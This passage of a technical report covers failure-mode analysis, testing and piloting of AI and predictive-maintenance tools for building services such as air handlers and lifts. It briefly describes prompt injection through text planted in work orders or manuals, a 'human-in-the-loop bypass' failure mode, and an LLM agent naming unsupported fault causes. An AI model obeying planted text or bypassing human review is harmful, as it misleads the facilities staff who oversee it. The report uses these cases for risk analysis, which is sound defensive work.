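| Sensor drifts | Age or dirt | The tool misses a leaking valve or gives a false alarm | Yearly calibration | Compare with nearby sensors every month (controls engineer) |
| Data point has the wrong label | Someone swaps two AHUs' names when replacing a controller | A technician visits a healthy AHU while another one fails | None before the visit | Change one reading on site and see which label responds (controls engineer) |
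| Machine type is absent from the training data | The supplier trained the model on a different kind of lift | "No warning" means very little for these lifts | None | Leave them out of the tool and service them by the calendar (lift engineer) |
| Model changes without notice | The supplier installs an update overnight | The number of warnings falls and missed failures rise | Someone may notice a quiet month | Require notice in the contract and rerun last year's data after each update (contract manager) |
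| Tool reads a lost data feed as "healthy" | Power cut, expired SIM card or changed password | A lift fails without a warning | A dashboard that nobody checks | Add a "no data" output (supplier, with the facilities manager checking) |
| Season or occupancy changes | Heating starts in October or a new tenant moves in | False alarms pile up and staff start to ignore them | Technicians complain | Review the threshold on fixed dates (facilities manager) |
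| Warning goes to the wrong contractor | The contract changed but the contact list did not | A repair starts a day or two late | The contractor usually phones back | Test the contact list every month (helpdesk manager) |
| Staff drop a planned lift inspection | They trust the tool | Nobody sees a dangerous defect, such as a worn brake | The compliance calendar shows an overdue date | Forbid postponement based on the tool (lift engineer) |
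| LLM summary omits a fire-safety clause | The clause is in an appendix to a long document | A builder leaves gaps around pipes unsealed, and a fire spreads | None, if the reviewer reads only the summary | Read the fire clauses in the original (fire engineer) |

Five of the nine failures in the table have little to do with the model itself. Even with a perfect model, sensors would drift and contact lists would go out of date. A firm can find these five without the supplier's help, which partly answers the complaint that suppliers won't say how their products work. A single entry for erroneous outputs in the RICS risk register might cover most of the table.

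Good evidence supports the row about missing machine types. Neubauer and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning an LLM raised its accuracy on AHU faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model then scored above 98% on AHUs from other datasets, but chillers and the terminal units that regulate air to individual rooms each needed separate fine-tuning. None of the 66 studies in their review covered heat pumps, whose faults produce different patterns in the data. An owner who replaces a boiler with a heat pump should therefore add a row.

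### How to rank the rows, and how ranking goes wrong

Teams traditionally rank rows by a risk priority number. They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three, so the result lies between 1 and 1,000. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect.

Ratings are more useful when the team agrees on what they mean. In the medical FMEA, the occurrence scale runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. For the example portfolio, with 3,000 machine-weeks a year, these limits correspond to about one wrong output every three years and 150 wrong outputs a year. The detection scale rates the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

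The ratings below are again invented. The last column comes from a newer method, action priority.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reads a lost data feed as "healthy" | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 | High |
| Machine type is absent from the training data | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 | High |
| Model changes without notice | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 | Medium |
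| Sensor drifts | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 | Medium |
| LLM summary omits a fire-safety clause | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 | High |
| Data point has the wrong label | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 | Medium |
| Season or occupancy changes | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 | Medium |
| Warning goes to the wrong contractor | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | Low |
| Staff drop a planned lift inspection | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |

The failure in the bottom row could kill a passenger on an ordinary working day. Its score is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, lower than the 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 for a misdirected warning, which usually leads to a phone call and a short delay. Multiplication gives all three ratings equal weight, so low ratings for occurrence and detection can offset a severity rating of 10. Some customers require action above a fixed score, a practice that Barsalou says firms should avoid. With a threshold of 100, this firm would act on six rows but not on the lift inspection.

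Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, found other problems with the risk priority number. The ratings can produce only 12% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the next possible score below 1,000 is 900. The scores 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings. If occurrence and detection are both rated 8, one extra point of severity adds 64 to the score, even though the team may have disagreed about that point.

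Some industries now use action priority instead. The American and German car-industry bodies introduced it in a joint handbook in 2019, and SAE International (2021) added it to its own FMEA standard. The team looks up the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table, in that order, and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low. For High, the team must either take action or explain in writing why the existing controls are enough. For Medium, it should do one or the other, and for Low, it doesn't have to do either.

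Action priority rightly ranks the fire-safety clause above the drifting sensor. Both score 210, but the clause gets High and the sensor Medium. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, while 3,199 had High priority. Firms that act only on High could therefore have less to do than firms that act on every score of 100 or more, and they would also catch 249 combinations that scored below 100. Real ratings aren't spread evenly from 1 to 10 as these were, so the reduction in work at any particular firm could be quite different.

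Action priority still rates the lift inspection Low, the same as the misdirected warning. In the full table, which the software vendor Relyence reproduces in *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a severity of 10 with occurrence and detection both at 2 gives Low. *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) shows the same result. It also reports that the handbook recommends drawing management's attention to the most severe failures only if their priority is High or Medium. If the priority is Low, the firm may write "No further actions required".

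The table also has abrupt steps. If the team rated occurrence at 4 instead of 3, with severity at 10 and detection at 2, the priority would go straight from Low to High. A firm without data on dropped inspections can't tell whether occurrence should be rated 3 or 4.

There are several ways to repair this. According to Quality Digest (2020), an older car-industry rule required attention for every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, by the consultant Mark Durivage, offers a table with only three levels for each rating, in which a catastrophic failure never falls below Medium. IEC 60812 includes a version that adds the ratings, for use when the scales are logarithmic. Addition correctly ranks the lift inspection (14) above the misdirected warning (12), but it also gives 14 to a trivial fault rated 2, 6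 and 6. Ciani and colleagues conclude that no simple formula fixes every problem.

The older rule seems best for buildings. If a failure could kill someone, the team should decide what to do about it and who is responsible before calculating anything.

Reducing a failure's severity usually requires a design change, not just better detection. Barsalou describes a university that used FMEA to plan new housing and rated high renovation costs at 7 for severity. It switched to interior rooms with layouts that were easy to change, and the rating fell to 3. Requiring lift inspections on fixed dates works in a similar way. The tool can still be wrong about a brake, but its error no longer affects when an engineer inspects the brake.

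### Failure modes of language-model tools

Teams can start with the six failure modes that Neubauer and colleagues list as recurring in the LLM studies they reviewed. The reviewers searched the Scopus database, found 142 records, and excluded 76 that were off topic or had no proper evaluation. They then coded each remaining study by task, method, strength of evidence, readiness, and who makes the final decision.

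A tool counted as ready now only if it had seen sustained or repeated use in a working building under human oversight, and none of the 66 papers described one that had. Only four papers reported a short pilot in a real building, and two of those described the same office. Three papers were classed as near-term. Two were the papers about that office, where an LLM adjusted the heating and cooling, and the third was about extracting information from the documents of 13 buildings. All nine papers on fault detection and diagnosis were classed as research-only because none had tested its tool in live operation.

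These counts have weaknesses besides the age of the models. One person did all the coding, and readiness is partly a matter of judgement. The search may also have missed recent products and unpublished failures. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a current product from the readiness ratings, but the failure modes are still useful as prompts for an FMEA:

- Brittle reasoning. The LLM names the right fault for the wrong reason, or recommends something different on a second run.
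- Errors in generated logic. It writes code that runs but uses the wrong sensor or the wrong period of data.
- Building models that run but are wrong. A simulation gives plausible results from an incorrect floor area or heating schedule.
- Plausible but unfaithful explanations. The text is persuasive but does not give the real reason for a decision.
- Slow answers. Responses take seconds or minutes, which is too long for some control tasks.
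- Dependence on proprietary models. A supplier changes the model without notice, and nobody can reproduce last month's result.

Neubauer and colleagues consider brittle reasoning the most dangerous failure mode for building systems. They expect newer reasoning models to reduce it but to answer more slowly. Slowness would matter more for an LLM that controlled dampers, but it hardly matters for a list that comes out once a week, so the example firm could leave out the row on slow answers.

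They also set out a minimum package for any LLM in these systems. The right-hand column applies it to an assistant that helps technicians diagnose AHU faults.

| Requirement | What the firm might do |
|---|---|
| Ground answers in trusted documents, equipment data or logs | Have the assistant link each answer to a page of the AHU manual |
| Have a person review outputs that affect safety before anyone acts on them | Send suggested repairs to an engineer for approval |
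| Put fixed safety limits outside the LLM | Keep the freeze-protection thermostat independent of it |
| Provide a fallback or manual override | Let technicians work from the manual and the BMS when the assistant is down |
| Log prompts, retrieved sources, outputs and overrides | Store them with the work order |
| Evaluate the tool on real building data before deployment | Try it on last year's confirmed faults |

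Human review is the weakest part of the package. It is the main defence against persuasive but unfaithful explanations, which Neubauer and colleagues say are hard to detect without expertise in the field. Reviewers do better if they know in advance that a fluent explanation is not evidence, and if they can check the diagnosis another way, such as with a temperature reading.

The six failure modes also omit prompt injection, a risk that the review raises elsewhere. Someone could put text in a work order or manual that an LLM then treats as an instruction. A firm whose assistant reads contractors' notes should give prompt injection its own row in the failure-mode analysis.

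The questions and answers in RICS's *Responsible use of AI* give these examples of failure modes: poor access controls, altered or corrupted data, outputs that violate somebody's rights, amplified bias, misinterpreted instructions, and "human-in-the-loop bypass". RICS adds that a hallucination (false or invented output) can be either a limitation or a failure mode.

The bypass is a useful addition because the review's list has nothing like it. In the example portfolio, it could happen if someone connected the tool to the work-order system to save time, so that contractors received jobs the facilities manager had never seen. But the RICS list mixes causes with effects. Poor access control is a cause and a violation of rights is an effect, so they belong in different columns of an FMEA. Neither list includes a warning that goes to the wrong contractor. The team has to trace a warning through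 its own building and contracts to find that sort of failure.

### Failures that nobody listed

Critics of FMEA argue that a learned model can fail in ways nobody thought to list. An experienced engineer knows that a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. But a neural network trained on thousands of readings may respond badly to a combination of temperature, load and occupancy that no one has considered, and the team can't find the weak spot by reading the code.

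The medical FMEA partly addresses this problem by grouping the causes of a faulty prediction under three headings: hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. A team can include "wrong output, cause unknown" as a failure mode and still work out its effects, how anyone would notice it, and what to do. Including this row is better than leaving the failure out, although it is less satisfying than identifying a specific cause, and its occurrence rating is little more than a guess.

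Failures also combine. Barsalou acknowledges that FMEA does not consider failure modes that result from several events together. Suppose the heating season brings a wave of false alarms, so the facilities manager asks the supplier to raise the threshold. Meanwhile, a sensor on one AHU has drifted, and its readings make a failing fan look slightly healthier than it is. The tool would still have produced a warning at the old threshold, but it doesn't at the new one. The table lists a sensible action for the heating season and another for the sensor, but nobody has considered the two together.

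Teams can catch some combinations of failures by looking for shared causes, and IEC includes an example report on parts that might fail for a common reason. A power cut could stop both a lift and the gateway that monitors it. But a table with nine rows has 36 possible pairs, and one with hundreds of rows has far too many to examine.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) examines FMEA and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for machine learning. It describes FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and STPA as one for identifying unsafe states of a system. The difference matters because a system can be unsafe even when every part works as its designer intended.

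An STPA team first identifies the people with a stake in the system, what they value, and the losses to prevent. For the portfolio, the losses might be an injured passenger, a closed building and a bill for unnecessary repairs. The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback. The facilities manager controls the contractors by issuing and postponing work orders, and the contractors control the machines. Feedback comes from the tool's outputs, technicians' reports and tenants' complaints.

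Next, the team asks when each control action would be unsafe. Someone might fail to take an action when it is necessary, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen and how to prevent it.

Postponing a lift's service is unsafe whenever the lift is wearing out, whatever made the manager think it was safe. The manager could have been misled by a drifting sensor, an overnight update, or a neural network error that no one has ever seen. A rule that nobody may exceed the manufacturer's maximum service interval protects passengers in all these cases, even though the team didn't predict the last one. A firm can therefore limit the harm from a failure without knowing its cause, which is a strong reply to the critics.

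Under this rule, however, a firm that keeps every calendar visit gives up much of the saving from predictive maintenance. Keeping the visits is an easy choice for lift brakes but a harder one for an office AHU, where the worst likely result is an afternoon of stuffy air. Many firms would reasonably let the tool lengthen the interval there. STPA is also limited by what the team knows about the system. If the team doesn't know that the supplier can change the threshold remotely, it will leave the supplier out of the diagram.

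There is less evidence on whether either method prevents accidents with AI tools. The medical paper concludes that a machine-learning system fits smoothly into an FMEA and shows this with a simplified table. That makes the method practical but doesn't establish that it reduced harm to patients. The better argument for the analysis is that it takes a few afternoons and can expose problems that are cheap to fix, such as a dashboard nobody checks.

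### Updating the table after incidents

An FMEA helps most when the team starts it before problems happen. But IEC expects teams to repeat the analysis as they learn more, and Barsalou calls the table a "living document" that firms should revise and date after a complaint or a change to the product.

When an AHU in the portfolio breaks down without a warning, the team should look in the table for the row that describes what happened. If there is no such row, the team should add one. If there is, either the action didn't work or nobody carried it out, and the ratings probably need to change. The team should also review the table when the supplier updates the model, when the owner installs a new type of machine, and when a contractor changes. Firms with several buildings can copy the table from one to the next, but should check every rating, because a gateway that is reliable in one basement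 may lose its signal in another.

Some researchers want software to do part of this work. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such attempts, describes a study that trained models on 1,532 recorded failures to predict the ratings. Another study automated the scoring of construction risks such as project delays and workers' falls. According to the review, reassessing every failure by hand becomes impractical in complex or fast-changing systems.

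Large contractors with years of incident records might benefit from a model that learns from them, but the example portfolio has about 60 machine failures a year, and only some would reveal anything about the tool. Incident records also contain only what somebody noticed. If the lift gateway is down for a week in which no lift fails, there may be no incident to record, so the model would underestimate how often the gateway fails.

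People make the same mistake when they fill in the occurrence column from memory. Those ratings will be mostly guesswork until the firm measures how often the tool is wrong on the firm's own machines.

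## The case for testing the tool on the building's own data

People who favour measurement consider a tool fit for its purpose if it catches enough of the building's failures without causing too many wasted visits. They would test it on the building's own data and count both instead of guessing. A surveyor's signature doesn't provide either number, and neither does an FMEA, because a team could write much the same table for a tool that catches nine in ten failures and for one that catches three in ten.

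A supplier's figures are less helpful than they look because they come from other machines, with different sensors and maintenance habits, and depend on definitions that a brochure may leave out.

### What counts as a fault, and what counts as one test

Testing a tool means comparing its outputs with the faults that were actually present, so the tester must first define a fault. *A performance evaluation framework for building fault detection and diagnosis algorithms* (Frank, Lin and colleagues, 2019) identifies three definitions in use. If an air handling unit's cooling valve sticks open, a condition-based definition counts the unit as faulty for as long as the valve is stuck. A behaviour-based definition counts it as faulty only while it does something wrong, such as heating and cooling the air at the same time, so it doesn't count as faulty on a hot day when it only needs to cool. An outcome-based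 definition counts it as faulty if it uses noticeably more chilled water than expected.

The choice of fault definition changes the tool's score even if the software stays the same. A condition-based definition labels the most cases as faulty, so the tool gets fewer false alarms and more missed faults. An outcome-based definition has the opposite effect. Frank and colleagues interviewed six specialists, who were very reluctant to pick one definition for every purpose. Frank and colleagues chose the condition-based one as the most practical for now, partly because it fits diagnosis best.

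Predictive maintenance probably needs to be tested against something closer to an outcome, since the firm is paying to avoid breakdowns. For the example portfolio, a failure could mean any unplanned stop that needs a technician, and a warning could count as correct if such a stop follows within a week.

The firm also has to decide what counts as one test case. It could be a single set of readings, a fixed period such as a day, a rolling window, or the time around an event. This choice affects the reported false-alarm rate. If a tool has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each healthy day, independently of the other days, its chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy week is about 7%. Two suppliers with equally good products could therefore advertise rates of 1% and 7%. Most of the specialists recommended periods of a day or longer, which match the way staff use these tools. The example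 portfolio uses a week.

### The rates to calculate

Once each case has a true label, a firm can assess the tool by counting its correct and incorrect results. *Metrics and Methods to Assess Building Fault Detection and Diagnosis Tools* (Frank, Lin and colleagues, 2019) collects the common measures. A firm should follow the report's written definitions of false alarms and missed faults, because the printed formulas for these have their denominators swapped.

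| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Real faults that drew a warning, divided by all real faults |
| False-alarm rate | Healthy cases that drew a warning, divided by all healthy cases |
| Precision | Correct warnings, divided by all warnings |
| Correct-diagnosis rate | Faults for which the tool named the right cause, divided by the faults it detected |
| No-detection rate | Cases where the tool gave no result, divided by all cases |

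The last measure is easy to forget. If 20 lifts lose their data connection for five weeks, the tool produces 100 machine-weeks of "no warning". Most of the lifts will be fine, so a careless tester would count those weeks as correct outputs, and the outage would make the tool look more accurate.

Diagnosis rates also need careful reading, because some published work calculates them as a share of detected faults and some as a share of all faults. If a tool detects 80 out of 100 faults and names the right cause for 60, its correct-diagnosis rate is 75% by the first method and 60% by the second.

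Most of these measures do not account for timing. Frank and colleagues consider timing less relevant in buildings, where staff review the outputs periodically and detection is seldom urgent. That seems right for a valve that wastes energy. But in predictive maintenance, a warning that arrives an hour before a lift stops is almost useless, so the firm should also record how many days' notice each correct warning gave.

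### The example portfolio in numbers

Suppose the tool has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would look good in a brochure. Of the 60 machine-weeks that precede a failure, it flags 48 and misses 12. In the other 2,940 machine-weeks, which are healthy, it raises 147 false alarms.

| Output | Machine fails | Machine does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely to fail" | 48 | 147 | 195 |
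| "No warning" | 12 | 2,793 | 2,805 |
| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The tool's precision is 48 ÷ 195, or about 25%. It wrongly flags only one healthy machine-week in 20, but healthy machine-weeks outnumber failing ones 49 to 1, so about three warnings in four are false. Staff would get about four warnings a week, and on average one would be real.

Overall accuracy, which counts every correct output, is a poor guide here. This tool is right in 94.7% of machine-weeks, but a tool that never gave a warning would be right in 98%.

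Precision also depends on the mix of cases in the test. A test dataset described below has 47 faulty days and 28 healthy ones. With the same 80% and 5% rates, the tool's precision would be about 96% on that dataset, compared with 25% on the portfolio. A buyer who sees a high precision figure should ask what share of the test cases were faulty.

Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa also point out that papers usually report precision and the detection rate, but readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate from these without knowing how often failures occur. A tool with 25% precision and 80% detection has a false-alarm rate of 5% if failures follow 2% of machine-weeks, as in the portfolio. If failures followed 20% of machine-weeks, the false-alarm rate would be about 61%.

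### When a warning is worth a visit

A precision as low as 25% can be acceptable, depending on what a visit costs and how much averting a failure saves. Suppose a visit costs £200 and averting a failure saves £2,000. A visit is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10%, since 10% of £2,000 is £200. At 25% precision, the average visit costs £200 and saves £500.

Over a year, the firm would spend £39,000 on 195 visits and save £96,000 on 48 failures, a gain of £57,000 before it pays for the software. The visits would break even at a false-alarm rate of nearly 15%. A machine marked "no warning" has a 0.4% chance of failing, so it isn't worth an extra visit.

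These sums optimistically assume that every correct warning averts a failure. Parts arrive late, and technicians sometimes inspect a failing machine and find nothing. If half the correct warnings averted a failure, the gain would fall to £9,000, and the software licence could easily cost more than that. At about 40%, the firm would only break even on the visits.

The threshold should also differ between machines. If a failure cost £20,000 instead of £2,000, a visit would be worthwhile at a 1% chance of failure. The average machine in the portfolio has a 2% chance of failing in any week, so the firm would do better to inspect machines with failures this expensive on a fixed schedule and use the tool only for extra warnings. The firm shouldn't use this calculation for failures that could injure someone.

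### What tests of real products have found

In *Building fault detection and diagnostics* (2020), Lin, Kramer and Granderson of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested two commercial FDD products and a version of the NIST rules on AHU data. The data came from test facilities and simulations and covered the 47 faulty and 28 fault-free days mentioned above. The researchers introduced one fault on each faulty day, such as a stuck damper, a leaking valve or a biased temperature sensor. The suppliers received the readings and a description of the equipment, but not the list of faults.

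Detection rates ranged from 70% to 94%, and false-alarm rates from 36% to 86%. The algorithm that caught the most faults also produced the most false alarms. The algorithms diagnosed the fault correctly on 51% to 66% of all faulty days, but the scoring was generous. For one leaking heating valve, a product listed 12 possible causes under three headings, and the researchers counted this as correct because the leak was among them.

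If these false-alarm rates carried over to the example portfolio, the tool would be a waste of money. Even at 36%, with all 60 failures caught, precision would be about 5%, half of what is needed to justify a visit. But the rates may not carry over, because the test counted days and faults instead of weeks and failures, the suppliers used default thresholds that would normally be adjusted for each building, and 28 healthy days is a small sample. Lin and colleagues say the dataset is too limited to rank products, and the products tested have probably changed since. The result is still a good reason not to assume a 5% false-alarm rate.

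Field checks find errors that laboratory tests would not. *Field measurement-based validation of fault diagnostics for commercial building HVAC systems* (Ebrahimifakhar, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports on visits to two shops where one FDD tool monitored 49 rooftop air-conditioning units. Inspectors found that the tool had reported faults that did not exist, missed real ones, and was not designed to detect others. In one building it classified all 27 carbon dioxide sensors as faulty, when in fact none had ever been installed. A morning on site would have been enough to remove those false entries. The sample is too small to give error rates.

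Despite such errors, FDD users seem to benefit. Lin and colleagues also collected energy figures from 26 organisations with FDD in 550 buildings. The median organisation used 8% less energy than before, with changes ranging from a 1% increase to a 31% saving. The software accounts for only part of the savings, because many of these organisations were also replacing equipment or running other energy programmes, and the researchers could not adjust for changes in occupancy. The organisations also belonged to a partnership for users of such software, whose members are probably keener than average.

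The median organisation paid $12,500 per building to set up the software, $4,000 a year in fees and $15,000 a year for staff to review the outputs and fix what they found. Staff cost nearly four times as much as the fees, so a tool with many false alarms can be expensive even if the software is free. None of these figures covers breakdowns, so an 8% energy saving isn't evidence that predictive maintenance will keep a firm's lifts running.

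### Whether the building can support the tool

An AI tool can test poorly because the building doesn't supply enough data. Jung's readiness study separates missing data from AI errors, and its approach is worth copying before a pilot starts. The study sorts questions into three levels: reporting a reading, judging it against a reference such as a target temperature, and naming the cause of a problem. Jung then gave an AI agent a simulated large office with very few sensors and added more in stages.

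Room temperatures alone were enough to answer 7 of the 76 items on the list. Adding target temperatures, occupancy, meter readings and equipment power raised that to 49, the 64% mentioned earlier. The agent, a fairly small language model that runs on a local computer, answered nearly everything the data allowed at every stage. For reporting and judging, this office therefore needed additional data much more than a better model. The real buildings in the study had even less data.

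A list of sensors can also be misleading. Jung examined eight real buildings closely and found that a quarter of the data series were unusable. All 104 occupancy sensors had recorded a single value all year. Where the data was usable, the agent answered 95% of the questions correctly, but all the questions concerned temperatures and their controls.

The more worrying results concern questions the data couldn't answer. The agent did well when these questions asked for a reading or a judgement, answering only 8 of 331. Each of those answers used a design temperature from the building's records in place of the missing live value. But when asked for the cause of a fault, the agent named a cause in 48 of the 80 runs where the data could not distinguish between the two candidates. Jung then supplied the missing data, and the agent named the right cause in only 33 of 80 runs, although a simple fixed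 rule would have found it every time.

This part of the study used four fault scenarios in one simulated building, and a stronger model might well do better. But a firm can easily run the same check on its own assistant by hiding a sensor that the diagnosis depends on, asking for the cause, and seeing whether the assistant's answer is that the cause can't be determined.

### Evidence on lifts and construction images

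Good field evidence on predicting lift failures is hard to find. Wang, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Elevator Condition Monitoring*, say that real records of abnormal lifts are scarce and that much earlier work depends on laboratory data. They trained a model on electrical current readings from working lifts and tested it on several splits of the recordings. This is better evidence than laboratory data, but the test still uses past data, and a live service must also cope with lost connections and new faults. *Low-Data Predictive Maintenance of Railway Station Doors and Elevators* (2026) estimates wear from passenger numbers and replaces six calendar maintenance sessions with four grouped ones. The comparison is entirely simulated, and the paper leaves checking it against maintenance records for later.

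An older field study measured real breakdowns, but its design was weak. Salter, in *The Effectiveness of Remote Lift Monitoring with Regards to Lift Reliability*, compared goods lifts at a retailer for 160 days before and after his lift company connected them to remote monitoring. Call-outs fell by 63%. However, only seven sites had full data, and the company also increased maintenance on the busiest lifts, in some cases doubling the visits. One lift had needed 31 call-outs in the six months before monitoring, while the retailer's lifts averaged about six faults each. A lift with an unusually bad half-year will often improve anyway. The monitoring may have helped a lot, but the study had no similar unmonitored lifts for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

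Construction tools have more test data, and it supports local testing quite strongly. *iVISION-2DCD* (2026) tests software that finds changes between photographs of a building site. The score is the area where the software's marking overlaps the true change, divided by the total area that either covers. One leading method scored 85% and 91% on two standard datasets but 53% on the site photographs. The method that ranked first on the site photographs had ranked 16th or lower on three other datasets, and a method that ranked first on one of those three ranked eighth on the site photographs. A contractor who chose from the published rankings could have rejected the tool that worked best on the site.

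Results for defect detection are more mixed. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), models trained for the task reached an average precision of about 35% at locating defects in photographs of civil infrastructure, and did worse on critical structural defects. The paper calls this insufficient for real use. But *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models with no special training outlined building defects about as well as specialised ones, with overlap scores of 0.68 to 0.69. The second test scored outlines only inside regions that an earlier step had selected, which probably made the task easier. Early mistakes in that test, such as calling a stain a crack, also carried through to later steps.

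The two papers use different images and scores, so a contractor can't average their results to predict how well the software will work on its own façades. The contractor can take 200 of its own photographs, have an experienced inspector mark them without seeing the software's output, and compare the inspector's marks with that output in a few days. Predictive maintenance takes longer to test because the firm has to wait for machines to fail.

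### How to run a pilot

The firm should first test the tool on past failures. For the example portfolio, it would give the supplier last year's readings without the breakdown dates, as Lin and colleagues did with their suppliers, and count how many of the 60 breakdowns the tool flags. The supplier must not have trained the model on that year's data, or the test will mostly measure memorization.

A replay can't show how the tool handles the live data feed, so the next step is to run it silently beside existing maintenance. The tool produces its weekly outputs, someone outside the maintenance team stores them, and the technicians carry on as usual without seeing them. A technician who acts on a warning may prevent the failure, and then nobody knows whether the warning was right. The one exception is an output that suggests danger to passengers, which the person storing the outputs must pass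 on. The firm can mark that case separately.

Before the tool produces its first output, the firm should write down the minimum results it will accept. It might require the tool to catch at least 42 of 60 failures and at least 20% of its warnings to be correct. That 20% is twice the break-even figure, which leaves room for warnings that come too late. If the firm waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to choose a pass mark that the tool has already met. The firm should also score whatever it uses now, such as fixed alarm limits, on the same weeks, because a tool that catches 48 failures is much less impressive if the old alarms caught 45.

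*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a similar procedure in another industry, where a model predicts failures of the processors used in AI data centres. Every false alarm meant moving work to other machines and running diagnostics, so the engineers chose the threshold that gave the highest precision while still catching a minimum share of failures. They put a new model into service only if it met a set precision, and even a high-confidence alert led to further checks before anyone replaced hardware. They ran the model for a month on more than 10,000 processors but published only its precision, because the total number of failures was confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how many failures the model missed. A building owner has that total in the repair log and should insist that the test use it to count missed failures.

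The length of the pilot depends on which rate the firm wants to measure. In three months, the portfolio would have about 735 healthy machine-weeks and 15 failures. If the tool raised 37 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would probably be between 4% and 7%, which is precise enough. If it caught 12 of the 15 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 55% and 93%. After a full year, with 48 of 60 caught, that range would narrow to between 68% and 88%. The true ranges are somewhat wider than these, because weeks from the same machine resemble one another. A year would also cover the heating and cooling seasons.

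The supplier may want to adjust the threshold halfway through. This is reasonable, but only the weeks after the adjustment should count towards the pass mark.

A pass applies only to the model version and the machines the firm tested. When the supplier updates the model, the firm should replay the stored year and compare the new outputs with the old ones for each machine. It should add recent failures to each replay, because otherwise the supplier may end up with a model that detects last year's breakdowns well but not newer ones. When the owner replaces an AHU, the new unit needs its own silent period because the old readings don't describe it.

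Performance can also drift without anyone changing the software or the equipment, for example when a tenant moves to hybrid working. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa note that such changes in the data may make retraining necessary. A change in the number of warnings is an early sign that is easy to track. If the portfolio normally gets about 16 a month and then gets two, somebody should find out why. Once the tool is live, technicians also need to write down what they found before they repair it, because a prevented failure looks the same as a false alarm in the breakdown log.

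### Failures too rare to measure

Critics of this approach say it works for the failures that matter least. Fans and pumps break often enough to test the tool on, but a firm with 20 lifts may go decades without a serious brake failure. Even catching three out of three brake failures would prove little, because a tool that detects only 37% of them would do that about one time in 20.

The critics are right about this, and a longer pilot won't solve the problem. Pooling results from thousands of lifts would provide a larger sample, and suppliers are best placed to do it. But the pooled lifts may differ from the firm's in age, make and use, and the construction photographs show how badly results can transfer.

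A firm can partly test the tool by planting faults. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.11 Fault Detection and Diagnostics (FDD) for Packaged Direct-Expansion (DX) Units Acceptance* describes a California test in which the FDD system on a newly installed air-conditioning unit must detect and report a disconnected outdoor temperature sensor. The functional tests take one to two hours. A firm could do the same with a closed damper or an unplugged gateway, and would learn in an afternoon whether the warning reaches the screen. This tests only the faults that somebody thought to plant, and a sudden disconnection is easier to detect than slow wear. Some faults, such as a damaged brake, are also too dangerous to plant.

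The firm therefore has no local detection rate for brakes and should not act as if it did. It can still measure how many false brake alarms the tool raises, and it can treat any correct warning as a bonus on top of the fixed inspections required by the failure analysis.

If the example tool saves £57,000 a year, every three months of running it silently also costs the firm about £14,000 in failures it could have prevented. But if the tool's false-alarm rate is 36%, acting on every warning would lose about £31,000 over the same period. A reasonable compromise is to replay the past year, run the tool silently for three months to rule out a very high false-alarm rate, and then let technicians act on warnings about the AHUs while the lifts stay in the silent pilot for the rest of the year.

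## The case for letting software act without waiting for a person

A tool that passes its pilot can still save the firm nothing if nobody acts on its warnings. If fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software finds an air-handling unit running all weekend in an empty office, the unit keeps running until a person reads the warning and changes the schedule. Pritoni, Lin and colleagues write in *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (2022) that this dependence on people often leads to delay or inaction. All seven FDD suppliers and both facility managers they interviewed recognised the problem. Several suppliers said that small operations teams may struggle to respond to fault reports in time.

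The US heating and cooling industry also has a workforce shortage, according to NIST. Jessica Granderson of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told *Buildings* that automatic correction can resolve problems within hours instead of leaving them for weeks or months, which frees skilled people for harder ones.

Supporters of automatic action also argue that it can be safer than waiting for a person. In a busy building, nobody may open a warning, and a small, reversible change within fixed limits could easily do less harm than leaving it unread. Critics tend instead to compare automatic action with a careful engineer who reads every warning.

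The argument for letting software act without waiting for a person is strongest for settings that software can change directly, such as temperature. Software can't replace a worn bearing, so in predictive maintenance the firm mostly has to decide whether the software may book a visit, postpone one or stop a machine.

The smaller buildings that most need automatic action may be the least able to use it. According to NIST, 60% of US commercial buildings over 4,600 square metres have a building management system (BMS), but only 13% of smaller ones do. Without one, the software usually has nothing to send its corrections to.

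### Seven automatic corrections in four buildings

FDD software normally reads data from the BMS and can't change anything. Pritoni and colleagues, also at the Berkeley laboratory, worked with two partners to let it send commands back. One partner ran two buildings on a campus in Berkeley and customised its own FDD software. The other was an FDD supplier with test sites in Vancouver and Atlanta. Between late 2019 and early 2021, they tried seven corrections on equipment including AHUs, fan coils and room terminal units. The corrections follow written engineering rules, not AI, but an AI tool with the same access would raise most of the same questions.

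| Problem | What the software does | Where the partners tested it | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operating schedule | Restores the saved schedule | 2 machines at two sites | Approves the correction |
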